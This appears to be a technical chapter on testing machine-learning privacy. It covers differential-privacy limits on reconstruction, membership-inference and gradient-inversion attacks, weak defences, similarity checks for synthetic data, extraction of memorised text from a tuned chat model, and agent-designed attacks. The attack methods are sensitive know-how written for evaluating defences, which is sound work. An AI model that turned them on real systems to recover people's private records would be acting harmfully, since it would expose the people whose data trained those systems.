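Choosing the design with the lowest leakage score leads developers to underestimate leakage, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. If 20 designs all leak at a rate of 10 per cent and the developer picks the one with the lowest score on 200 records, that score will be about 6 per cent on average, and the developer would publish a model that leaks considerably more than the test suggested. The chosen design therefore needs a final test on a third group of targets, not used to choose either the attack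 or the design.

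## Comparing attack results with the theoretical maximum

An attack's score is easier to interpret if the tester knows the highest score possible. For models trained with differential privacy, a theorem can give an upper limit on the success of any attack, including attacks not yet invented.

### Reconstruction robustness and the prior success probability

Balle and colleagues call a procedure *M* (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack gets within η of the target's record with a probability above γ. For every attack *R* and every set of known records *D*₋, this means

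$$\Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z,\,R(M(D_-\cup\{Z\}))) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma.$$

Here ℓ is the error function, and the target *Z* comes from a distribution π, called the prior, which represents what the attacker knows about the target before seeing the release. The limit γ depends on how easy the target is to guess from the prior alone:

$$\kappa = \max_{z_0}\,\Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z, z_0)\le\eta\big].$$

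This prior success probability, κ, is the success rate of the best single guess. It is 0.1 for ten equally likely candidates and 0.0001 for four random digits on a number plate. If 30 per cent of patients have the most common diagnosis, κ is 0.3. Counting less accurate guesses as successes raises κ.

Without a list of candidates, κ can be extremely small. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) consider an attacker who treats every brightness value as equally likely. This attacker's chance of guessing every pixel of an MNIST digit to within 32 brightness levels out of 256 is about 10<sup>−472</sup>. Real digits are mostly black, so an attacker who knew that would do better.

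### From a guess to a statistical test

The proof of the limit turns the attack into a test of whether a particular record *z* was in the data. The test runs the attack on the release and returns "present" if the attack's guess is within η of *z*.

How well any such test can work depends on the procedure's trade-off function, *f*. For a false-positive rate of at most α, *f*(α) is the lowest false-negative rate that any test can guarantee against the procedure. If the release reveals nothing, *f*(α) = 1 − α. The more it reveals, the lower *f* is. The argument then takes four steps:

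1. Let α<sub>*z*</sub> be the chance that the attack's guess is close to *z* when *z* was left out of the data. This is the test's false-positive rate.
2. When *z* is in the data, the attack's success probability equals the test's true-positive rate, which is at most 1 − *f*(α<sub>*z*</sub>).
3. Now average over the possible targets. If the target was left out, the release contains no information about which record was drawn, so the attack can't beat the best single guess. The average of α<sub>*z*</sub> is therefore at most κ.
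4. The curve 1 − *f* rises ever more slowly as α increases. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1 − *f*(α<sub>*z*</sub>) is therefore at most the value of 1 − *f* at the average α<sub>*z*</sub>.

Together these steps give

$$\text{success probability} \le 1 - f(\kappa).$$

Hayes and colleagues proved this in an equivalent form, and Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023) restated it with the trade-off function in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*. If a developer knows only ε and δ, the limit is κe<sup>ε</sup> + δ, or 1 if that is smaller. With ten candidates and δ near zero, this is 27 per cent at ε = 1 but reaches 100 per cent at ε = 2.3. The trade-off function of the actual procedure gives a much more useful limit at higher ε.

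### The limit for Gaussian noise

In full-batch DP-SGD, every record contributes to every training step. The noise multiplier, σ, is the size of the noise relative to the clipping limit. Over *T* steps, an attacker who sees every noisy gradient can combine the evidence, and the limit is

$$\text{success probability} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, give some values. With σ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 38.9 per cent after one step and 97.0 per cent after ten. With κ = 0.00001, it is only 0.1 per cent after one step.

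Balle and colleagues' earlier limit used ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For full-batch DP-SGD, ρ = *T*/(2σ²), and the earlier limit is

$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{\rho}\Big)^2\right)$$

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). In the example with κ = 0.1, this gives 52 per cent after one step instead of 38.9, and it rules out nothing after ten.

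### Estimating the limit for mini-batches

If training uses random mini-batches and each record enters a batch with probability *q*, the attacker doesn't know which gradients contain the target, and the limit has no simple formula. Hayes and colleagues show that the worst case reduces to a single number *w<sub>t</sub>* for each step. Without the target, *w<sub>t</sub>* is normal noise centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. With the target, the centre is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. A Monte Carlo simulation then estimates the limit:

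1. Draw *N* sequences of *T* numbers from the distribution without the target.
2. For each sequence, calculate how many times more likely it would be with the target:

$$r = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-q+q\,e^{(2w_t-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\right).$$

3. Keep the κ*N* sequences with the highest ratios.
4. Add up the ratios of those sequences and divide by *N*.

The sequences kept are those for which the best test with a false-positive rate of κ would classify the target as present. Their ratios convert how often they occur without the target into how often they occur with it. The published algorithm divides by the number of sequences kept instead of *N*, which seems to be a misprint. If the release leaked nothing, every ratio would be 1 and the result should be κ, but the printed version would return 1.

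A million samples took about 0.2 seconds for a single training step. In one setting with 100 steps, repeated estimates had a standard deviation below 0.0017. But Kaissis and colleagues found the method too variable for training on the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. With κ = 10<sup>−7</sup>, for instance, the method keeps only one sequence from a million samples. They propose an analytic approximation that takes about 1.5 seconds, but warn that an approximation isn't a valid upper limit until someone has verified it.

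### Three attacks on the same kind of model

Hayes and colleagues compared three attacks on two models trained with DP-SGD. One was a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The other was a large network already trained on ImageNet, whose last layer they retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Both DP-SGD runs used 100 full-batch steps and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>. In all three attacks, the attacker was an informed adversary who also knew the starting weights.

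| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker knows about the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor network | The final model | Similar images, used to train 40,000 shadow models | Failed at every reasonable ε |
| Gradient-based | All 100 noisy gradients | The label, image size and range of pixel values | Began to work at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 |
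| Candidate-list | All 100 noisy gradients | That the target is one of ten images | Came close to the theoretical limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100 on CIFAR-10 |

The gradient-based attack adapts gradient inversion from federated learning. For each training step, the attacker subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from the noisy sum, which leaves the target's clipped gradient plus noise. The attack starts with a random image and adjusts it a million times so that its gradients match these remainders across all 100 steps. Hayes and colleagues restarted the search up to five times because it sometimes failed.

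The candidate-list attack, which they call "prior-aware", needs no search. It calculates the clipped gradient that each candidate *z<sub>i</sub>* would have produced at each step and compares it with the remainder ḡ<sub>*t*</sub>:

$$\text{score}(z_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\langle \text{clip}(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z_i)),\; \bar g_t \big\rangle.$$

In this formula, ℓ is the training loss, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The attacker chooses the candidate with the highest score. The target's gradient adds a positive amount to its score at every step, while an unrelated candidate's gradient adds about zero on average.

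Hayes and colleagues ran this attack 10,000 times in each setting. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models and the limits calculated from the two formulas above. Their best model without differential privacy reached 93.9 per cent accuracy.

| ε | Model accuracy | Balle and colleagues' limit | Limit from the trade-off function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 99% | 76% |
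| 100 | 91.3% | 100% | Almost 100% |

At ε = 10, an attacker who had narrowed the target down to ten images would usually have picked the right one. A developer who ran only the first two attacks might have concluded that this setting was very safe.

### Access, prior knowledge and better algorithms

The gradient-based attack beat the reconstructor by orders of magnitude at high ε. The attacker had less prior knowledge than before, so the gain must have come from seeing the gradients, from a better algorithm or from both. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) shows that final weights alone can be enough for reconstruction in simpler models. Its attack on the noisy final weights of a linear regression provably works once ρ is far above *d*, the number of values in the record.

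The candidate-list attacker has the same access as the gradient-based attacker, plus a list of candidates. At low ε, that list accounts for nearly all the improvement in results. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that when ρ is far below *d*, no attack can accurately reconstruct a record whose values are independent and hard to predict. If those values are normally distributed with mean zero, the average squared error is at least e<sup>−2ρ/*d*</sup> times the error from guessing zero for every value. The CIFAR-10 model with ε = 10 has ρ of about 2, and its images have 3,072 values. For a record of that size with independent, normally distributed values, an attacker could reduce the error by at most about 0.1 per cent.

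This theory also roughly predicts the ε at which the gradient-based attack began to work. In full-batch training with δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, ρ equals the number of values in an image at ε of about 950 for MNIST (784 values) and about 3,400 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). Both ε values fall within the ranges where the attack began to succeed. But using the number of values as the threshold can overstate the protection, because neighbouring pixels in real images are closely related, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that records that vary in only *s* independent directions become vulnerable when ρ is around *s*.

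The algorithm made a difference too. On MNIST, Hayes and colleagues gave two attacks the same list of candidate images. The candidate-list attack used the list from the start, while the gradient-based attack used it only at the end, to choose the candidate closest to the image it had produced. The gradient-based attack did about an order of magnitude worse, whether the list had 2, 8 or 128 images. This figure presumably refers to the ε each attack needed, since success rates can't differ that much with two images.

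An experiment with mini-batches isolates the effect of the attack algorithm more cleanly, because it compares two attacks with the same access and the same candidate list. Hayes and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with *q* = 0.02, so the target contributed to only about 20 gradients. The original attack added up each candidate's scores from all 1,000 steps, most of which contained only noise. An improved version added up only each candidate's 20 highest scores. It did much better than the original and came fairly close to the theoretical maximum.

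The attack also relies heavily on knowing the other records. When the attacker didn't subtract the known gradients, success fell slightly with four other records in the data and fell to the level of random guessing with 128.

### What a small or large gap means

An attack that comes close to the limit is nearly optimal for the adversary that the theorem describes, so the developer gains little by looking for a better one. In the full-batch experiments, that adversary sees every gradient and knows every record except the target, so someone who downloads the finished model may be much less successful.

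A large gap is harder to interpret because the attack may be weak, as the original candidate-list attack was against mini-batches. A tester who suspects this should check whether the attack uses everything the assumed attacker has, including the sampling rate and the prior.

The limit may instead be loose. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, derived a rival limit from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. Hayes and colleagues compared it with their own for one training step with σ = 1, using the gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain:

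| Equally likely candidates | Guo and colleagues' limit | Their limit with a Monte Carlo estimate | Hayes and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

An attack on 100 candidates that achieved a gain of 0.07 would look weak beside the first limit and nearly optimal beside the last.

Attacks can't always reach even the tightest of these limits. The proof uses a separate best test for each candidate, but the attacker can name only one candidate. If ten candidates have gradients of equal size at right angles to each other, the best possible attack at ε = 10 succeeds about 67 per cent of the time, while the limit is 76 per cent.

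The limit also depends on the probability of the likeliest record in the prior. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that this probability can be far from a real attack's chance of success. An attack that recovers only rare values, like the one on rare passwords, could therefore reveal a lot about a few people while staying far below the limit.

The third possibility is that the real attacker has less information than the theorem assumes. Ziller and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the model's design and sees its gradients, but has no candidate records and knows nothing about the data except its size. This attacker uses a model whose gradient is a scaled copy of the record. With σ = 1 and a record of 1,000 values, the expected correlation between the noisy copy and the true record is at most 3.2 per cent after one step and 10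 per cent after ten. For an attacker with ten candidates, the chance of success is at most 38.9 per cent after one step and 97.0 per cent after ten. The correlation limits apply only to this attack, and someone who knew what such records usually look like might remove some of the noise.

### Where the gap widens

On MNIST, Hayes and colleagues varied the length of the list from 2 to 2,048 candidates. The attack stayed fairly close to the limit for ε below 10 and up to 1,024 candidates, but the gap widened with longer lists and higher ε. This may be partly because longer lists are likely to contain more images that resemble each other and produce similar gradients.

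The gap also widened when clipping had little effect. With a clipping limit of 0.1, training clipped every gradient and the attack closely matched the theoretical limit. With a clipping limit of 1, the average gradient size fell from 0.9 at ε = 1 to 0.5 at ε = 40, and the gap grew. The theorem assumes that the target's gradient is as large as clipping allows, but noise hides a smaller gradient more easily. Hayes and colleagues therefore suspect that these models leaked less than the theoretical limit allows. If so, a stronger attack wouldn't close the gap, because the theoretical limit is too high for these models.

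Small batches had a similar effect. With ten candidates, 100 steps and σ adjusted to keep ε at 4, the results were:

| Chance that a record enters a batch | Theoretical limit | Improved candidate-list attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20% | About 15% |
| 99% | About 35% | About 32% |

Random guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so the attack achieved about half of the possible gain in the first case and almost nine-tenths in the second.

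The limits also differ, although ε and δ are the same. Kaissis and colleagues explain that a single pair of ε and δ fixes only one point of comparison between two procedures, so their trade-off functions can still differ at κ, the false-positive rate that matters. A tester should therefore calculate the limit from σ, *q* and *T*, not from ε alone.

### When an attack exceeds the limit

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues exceeded these proven limits on correctly trained models by giving the attacker information about the target, so a result above the limit does not always mean there is a programming error, though it would normally suggest one. Using eight candidates, they repeated the full-batch experiment on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. An attacker who knew nothing specific about the target stayed within the limit, and they proved that the candidate-list attack is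 the best possible one in that case. Success exceeded the limit when the attacker also knew the image's label, and when the attacker knew the whole record and only had to infer membership.

These results are consistent with differential privacy. Step 3 of the proof assumes that, if the target was left out, the attacker's guess can't depend on which candidate is the target. That assumption fails if the attacker already has information about the target. Suppose the eight candidates are two images each of four digits. An attacker who knows the digit has only two images to choose from and is right half the time without looking at the model. This is above the 19 per cent limit calculated with κ = 1/8 at ε = 1.

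The mistake is to choose κ without accounting for what the attacker knows. With κ = 1/2, the limit becomes 61 per cent, which covers both the attacker's informed guess and whatever the model adds to it. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also prove a limit on reconstruction advantage, the gain from including the target's record. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows about the target, but it can greatly overstate the risk from an attacker who knows nothing specific about them.

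## How weak attacks underestimate leakage, and how to check for it

When an attack falls well short of the theoretical limit, or when there is no limit to compare it with, the attack itself may be weak. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five defences that have no mathematical guarantee. Using better attacks aimed at the most exposed records, they typically measured about ten times as much leakage as in a standard test, and more than fifty times as much for one defence.

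### A defence that exposes one person and passes

A standard test runs a membership attack on every record in a large dataset. It measures the true-positive rate, the share of training records the attack correctly identifies, at a threshold where the attack wrongly flags only a small share of non-training records, such as 0.1 per cent.

Aerni and colleagues show what is wrong with this by inventing an absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one person in advance, publishes a 1 if that person's record is in the training data and a 0 if not, and publishes nothing else. That person has no privacy at all, while everyone else is perfectly safe. For a dataset *D* of |*D*| records, any attack on this defence satisfies

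$$\text{true-positive rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With 50,000 records and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack identifies at most 0.102 per cent of the training records, barely more than the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Adding more people to the dataset makes the release look even safer without protecting the person who is exposed.

Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues took 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured the attack's success on each photograph separately. The attack detected the most exposed photograph in 99.9 per cent of the models trained on it, with false alarms in at most 0.1 per cent of the models trained without it. The standard test on the same kind of model gave a detection rate of about 4 per cent. The most exposed photographs had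 wrong labels (people labelled "truck"), were ambiguous (a bird on a car) or were unusual (an aeroplane without wings).

Few developers can train 20,000 models for a test. Aerni and colleagues got nearly the same result from 64 models by planting 500 canaries, photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels. A random label can't be predicted from similar photographs, so a model can only memorise it. Testing the 500 most exposed real photographs instead gave only 63 per cent, because few of them were as exposed as the worst.

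Canaries also need to differ from each other. If a tester planted 500 photographs of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of the 500 would stand out.

### Five defences tested again

Aerni and colleagues started from a leading membership attack called LiRA. To test one photograph, LiRA trains some shadow models with it and some without, and scores each model's confidence in the photograph's label. It then checks which group the released model's score fits better. Suppose the scores average 6 with the photograph and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 5 is about 55 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data than if it was not.

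For each defence, they trained 64 models, each on the same 49,500 photographs plus a random half of 500 targets. Each model was the victim once, with the other 63 as shadow models. The targets were ordinary photographs in the standard test and canaries in the stricter one.

HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the categories in the same order. This removes the signal LiRA relies on. Aerni and colleagues wrote an attack that uses only the predicted label. It runs the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a photograph and records which ones the model classifies correctly. This attack nearly tripled the true-positive rate on ordinary photographs, and using mislabelled canaries raised it much further.

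**Self-supervised learning** is a general training method, included because it happens to defeat a standard attack. An encoder first learns, without labels, to turn photographs into lists of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for altered copies of the same photograph. Only a small final layer then learns the labels, so most of the memorisation happens in the encoder, which LiRA doesn't test. The adapted attack checks how similar the encoder's outputs are for two altered copies of the target. On MoCo, one of two versions tested, this raised the rate on ordinary photographs from 2.0 to 23.6 per cent. Wrong labels have no effect on an encoder trained without labels, so the canaries here were photographs from a different collection, ImageNet.

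SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to match their outputs. For each photograph, it uses only the outputs of models that were not trained on that photograph. This protection fails if the data contain near-duplicates. A model that memorised a mislabelled photograph can output the same wrong label for the near-duplicate, which passes the label to the final model. The rate was 13.8 per cent with mislabelled canaries alone, 52.7 per cent when they had duplicates, and 99.7 per cent when the duplicate was always in the training data. Aerni and colleagues found some such pairs in CIFAR-10, though SELENA's designers had thought them unlikely in practice.

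**RelaxLoss** stops the training loss from falling below a set level. **Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD)** trains one model on the real data, then trains the released model only on synthetic images labelled by the first. LiRA worked unchanged against both defences once the targets were mislabelled canaries, even though some researchers had argued that DFKD protects privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the real ones.

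The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and the models' accuracy on new photographs in the stricter test.

| Defence | Standard test | Stricter test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
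| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, most noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

DFKD had the lowest score of the five defences in the standard test and the second highest in the stricter one. A developer who relied on the standard test could have chosen one of the worst options.

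### The comparison with DP-SGD

None of the original evaluations of these defences compared them with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues trained more accurate DP-SGD models by using newer techniques and much less noise. The lower noise made the formal guarantee meaningless, with ε above 3,000 for the model with 88.3 per cent accuracy and above 100 million for the one with 91.1 per cent. Yet HAMP, the best of the five defences, leaked about ten times as much as the 88.3 per cent model and was slightly less accurate.

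DP-SGD's low scores also call for some caution. Aerni and colleagues tested it with three kinds of canary but used only ordinary LiRA as the attack. They knew of no adapted attack that does better when the attacker sees only the final model, though someone may yet find one. DP-SGD's advantage also disappeared at the highest accuracy tested, where 63.2 per cent of the canaries were detectable. All the results come from one collection of small photographs.

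### What carries over to reconstruction

These are membership attacks, so the 72 per cent rate doesn't measure how many photographs an attacker could recover. But the standard test failed for reasons that also apply to reconstruction. An average can hide a few badly exposed people, as it did in the census, and an attack can fail because it targets the wrong part of the system. A developer choosing a defence against reconstruction should also compare it with DP-SGD at the same accuracy.

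A reconstruction test, however, needs different canaries, with contents that are hard to guess, such as a random number. A mislabelled photograph is easy to detect because the model memorises its odd label, but an attacker who recovers that label has picked one of only ten values. The *SoK* on synthetic tabular data found that the people most at risk can also differ between the two kinds of attack, although the generators ranked almost identically under both.

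### Defences against gradient inversion

In federated learning, participants can alter their gradients before sending them to reduce leakage. The 2019 paper that introduced practical gradient inversion suggested pruning, which sets the smallest entries in the gradient to zero. Against the paper's own attack, pruning more than 70 per cent of the entries made the reconstructed images unrecognisable.

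Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tried a newer attack and could still recognise images after 90 per cent pruning. They estimated that a safe level might be 99.9 per cent, which cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.4 to 83.6 per cent. Combining 90 per cent pruning with InstaHide, which blends each image with others and randomly flips the signs of pixel values, worked better. For batches of 32 images, this made reconstructions almost unrecognisable and lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

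Liu and colleagues then built a stronger attack that first recovers the values in one of the network's last layers, then searches for images that produce both those values and the observed gradient. When no defence was used, the attack reduced the average perceptual difference between the reconstructed and real images from 0.45 to 0.15 for batches of 32, so large batches protected the images less than they had seemed to.

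They also ran four attacks on each defence. Two of the settings, moderate noise and 90 per cent pruning, gave models with the same training loss, so those defences affected training about equally. The table shows the reconstruction errors for batches of eight images. A lower error means more leakage.

| Attack | Gradient noise | 90% pruning |
|---|---|---|
| The attack Huang and colleagues used | 0.31 | 0.30 |
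| Liu and colleagues' attack | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CPA | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Robbing the Fed | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A tester with only one of the first two attacks would have rated the defences about equal. Judged by the strongest attack on each, pruning protects the images much better (0.29 against 0.16). But Robbing the Fed needs a malicious server that changes the model it sends out, and CPA and the attack by Liu and colleagues need smaller changes to the model. If participants would notice any tampering, only the first row applies, and the two defences are about equal.

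*Learning to Invert* (2022) warns that testing defences only against attacks that search for a matching gradient may give a false sense of security. Its attack trains a network to turn gradients back into records, so a tester can retrain the network for each defence.

### Similarity scores for synthetic data

Many companies that sell synthetic data check its privacy by measuring how closely it resembles the real data. They hold back some real records from the generator, and the synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training records than the held-back records are. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposed a related score, the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to a held-back one. It argued that a share near 50 per cent makes a strong case for "plausible deniability for any individual".

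In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) looked at twelve such companies. All used similarity tests or filters, and five offered no differential privacy. They then constructed a release that passes three common tests but still exposes the most unusual people. It contains a very slightly altered copy of every outlier in the training data, plus five copies of one harmless record for every training record. The tests use averages or the 5th percentile of the distances, so the harmless copies hide the altered outliers. A release that exactly copies the held-back records also passes, even though it publishes half of the confidential data.

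They also attacked real generators through the similarity scores, which some companies show their customers. The attacker submits a candidate record together with many copies of a record whose distance from the real data is already known. The attacker can work out from the score how far the candidate is from the nearest real record, then change the candidate one field at a time until the distance is zero. Across five generators and five datasets, the attack recovered between 78 and 100 per cent of the outliers. Training the generator with differential privacy didn't prevent this, because the company calculated the scores from the unprotected data.

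Hiding the scores would stop that attack but not others. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked synthetic data without using the scores. In seven of nine combinations of generator and dataset, every release passed the similarity tests. Yet for some outliers, a membership attack ranked a release made with the person's record above one made without it more than 80 per cent of the time. Attacks on two diffusion models whose releases also passed identified over 10 per cent of the training records tested, with no false positives.

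The average distance between real and synthetic records was no better as a continuous measure of privacy. If greater distance meant more privacy, distance would have a strong negative correlation with attack success. For the diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, though each was calculated from only ten releases.

### Language models that withhold memorised text

Developers tune chat models to answer questions instead of continuing a passage, and some add filters that block output matching the training text. The usual extraction test relies on the model continuing a passage, so a tuned model can seem to have memorised very little. In 2023, researchers used a different attack on ChatGPT and extracted far more training text than the usual test had, including personal details. Tuning had made the model less likely to produce memorised text in normal use, but had not removed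 the memorised text from the model.

Filters that look only for exact matches miss near-copies, which made up most of the matches in Google's tests of Gemma 3. Developers should therefore test the model before tuning and without the filter, as well as the finished product. If the earlier version leaks much more, the finished product probably still contains memorised text that a better attack could extract.

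### Attacks designed by AI agents

AI agents can now search for better attacks. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes ideas, another improves the best designs so far, and others write the code, run it and analyse the results. The agents tried up to 100 designs for each model and dataset. The researchers then scored the best design on separate data.

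In one setting, the attack could see only the text that a language model generated. On scientific papers, the best design ranked a training passage above an unseen one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a leading attack designed by people. On medical papers, the rate rose only from 69 to 73 per cent.

The agents' attacks were less impressive at identifying passages with confidence. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of training passages identified rose from 6 to 8 per cent for scientific papers and from 2 to 13 per cent for computer code. Tran and colleagues also found that the attack designs that work can differ considerably between datasets, so a tester may need a new one for each.

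A separate system, also called *AutoMIA* (2026), has agents generate membership attacks and refine them using feedback. Both systems infer membership and don't reconstruct records.

### A checking procedure

A developer whose attack has failed, or has barely beaten the baseline, can check the attack as follows:

1. **Try it where it should succeed.** Run the attack on an undefended version of the system, then on one with a deliberate leak, such as a synthetic dataset with some real records copied into it. If the attack misses these, it has a bug or is too weak to be useful. Success shows only that it can find obvious leaks. LiRA detected all the mislabelled canaries in undefended models but fewer than 19 per cent of them in models protected by HAMP, where the label-only attack detected 28.5 per cent.

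2. **Adapt it to the defence.** List every way in which a training record can affect what the attacker sees, and design an attack for each. It also helps to switch off parts of the defence one at a time. When Aerni and colleagues switched off HAMP's random scores, LiRA found more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack had found with them on. The label-only attack therefore probably misses a lot. Testers can still fail to think of the right attack, and Aerni and colleagues couldn't improve on LiRA for DFKD despite trying.

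3. **Increase the computing power until the results level off.** Double the number of shadow models, search steps or attempts, and repeat until the score stops rising. A plateau may only be the limit of that particular method: against DP-SGD, the candidate-list attack succeeded at settings where the reconstructor network failed.

4. **Test the most exposed records.** Use real outliers and several kinds of canary, and report the worst group separately. The wrong canaries can hide most of the leakage. With mislabelled photographs alone, SELENA seemed to leak only about a quarter as much as it did with duplicates added. The best canaries can also change with the design. Mitchell and colleagues found that when fine-tuning could adjust more parameters, more random canaries were the easiest for the model to memorise.

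5. **Have an independent team try.** Give the team full details of the defence and the access a real attacker would have, but keep the correct answers back for scoring. Outsiders may spot an assumption that the developer has stopped noticing. But they may have too little time, or know only the same published attacks, so their failure is weak evidence of safety.

6. **Repeat the test when new attacks appear.** Keep the models, canaries and code so that this is quick. The developer can then fix the next version of a model or the next edition of a dataset. Retesting can't protect people whose records are in a dataset that others have already downloaded.

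### The cost of assuming too strong an attacker

Stronger attacks lead developers to add more protection, which usually makes the release less accurate and may be partly unnecessary. Huang and colleagues point out that the attack they studied assumed the server knew the label of every image, as well as statistics about the private batch that participants don't need to share. When they adapted the attack to estimate the missing statistics, it failed to produce a recognisable version of a single high-resolution photograph. A participant who pruned 99.9 per cent of the gradient to stop the original attack would lose about ten points of accuracy, perhaps without facing any attacker who has the information it assumes.

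Liu and colleagues make a similar argument against differential privacy in federated learning. They calculate that, for a two-layer network, the noise needed grows with the network's width and would make the gradients useless. They also give an example in which the noise seems unnecessary. With a simple linear model, the gradient can reveal just the sum of the records in a batch. This doesn't satisfy differential privacy, but an attacker who knows nothing else about the records can't separate them. An informed adversary, who knows every record but one, could subtract the known records from the sum to get the last one, so whether the noise is worth the damage to the gradients depends on whether such an attacker is plausible.

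Even the DP-SGD models that did well in Aerni and colleagues' comparison were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones.

Testers can limit this drawback by making realistic assumptions about what the attacker can see and know, while assuming that the attacker makes the best possible use of it. The label-only attack on HAMP, for example, revealed more leakage than LiRA while using less of the model's output. By contrast, the high scores for self-supervised learning apply only if the attacker can obtain the encoder. For an attacker who saw only the SimCLR classifier's outputs, adapting the attack raised the detection rate on ordinary photographs only from 5.8 to 7.1 per cent.

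## Choosing a leakage target and the noise that meets it

A developer who can measure leakage, or calculate a limit on it, still has to decide how much is acceptable. It is best to set this target before comparing the accuracy of different versions, because the developer may otherwise settle on whatever target the most accurate version happens to meet. A target can take several forms:

| Target | Example | Main weakness |
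|---|---|---|
| ε | ε is at most 4 | Releases with the same ε can leak different amounts |
| Success probability | No attack succeeds more than 25% of the time | Ignores how easy the record was to guess anyway |
| Gain over the baseline | The release adds at most 15 percentage points | Can be tiny even if an attack finds everyone with a rare disease |
| Ratio to the baseline | The release makes success at most 2.5 times as likely | Very strict for secrets that are hard to guess, and no limit at all for easy ones |
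| Rate in the worst-exposed group | At most 10% in any group | Small groups give imprecise estimates, and the tester may overlook a group |

### The same ε can allow different leakage

Many organisations set their target as a value of ε, but ε alone doesn't determine how often an attack can succeed. Hayes and colleagues kept ε at 4 and raised the chance that a record enters a batch from 1 to 99 per cent. The upper limit on the success rate of an attacker choosing among ten candidates rose from about 20 to 35 per cent, and their own attack became about twice as successful. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, so the same ε allowed a gain over guessing of about 10 points in one case and 25 in the other.

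The kind of noise matters too. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues compare ways for people to answer a multiple-choice question without trusting whoever collects the answers. In generalised randomised response, each person reports either their true answer or, with some probability, a different one chosen at random. In optimised unary encoding, each person sends a yes or no for every option, but says yes to their true answer only half the time and sometimes says yes to a false one. With 100 equally likely options and ε = 8, their formulas give a reconstruction advantage of at most 96 percentage points for randomised response and 49 for unary encoding. The advantage under unary encoding never exceeds 50 points, however large ε becomes.

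Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, found a similar difference in model training. They compared the usual Gaussian noise with noise that changes a gradient's direction but not its length. When both had the same formal guarantee, Gaussian noise gave more accurate models, while directional noise protected better against gradient inversion. They propose judging noise by its Bayes' capacity, the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's baseline chance of guessing a secret in one attempt.

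Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Privacy Variance* that the spread can be much wider in language models. They trained many versions of Llama-2-7b on profiles of invented authors, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ the same. They kept only versions that achieved at least 90 per cent of the best version's improvement over the original model, and asked each one which genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions named the right genre for more than 80 per cent of the authors, while others revealed very little.

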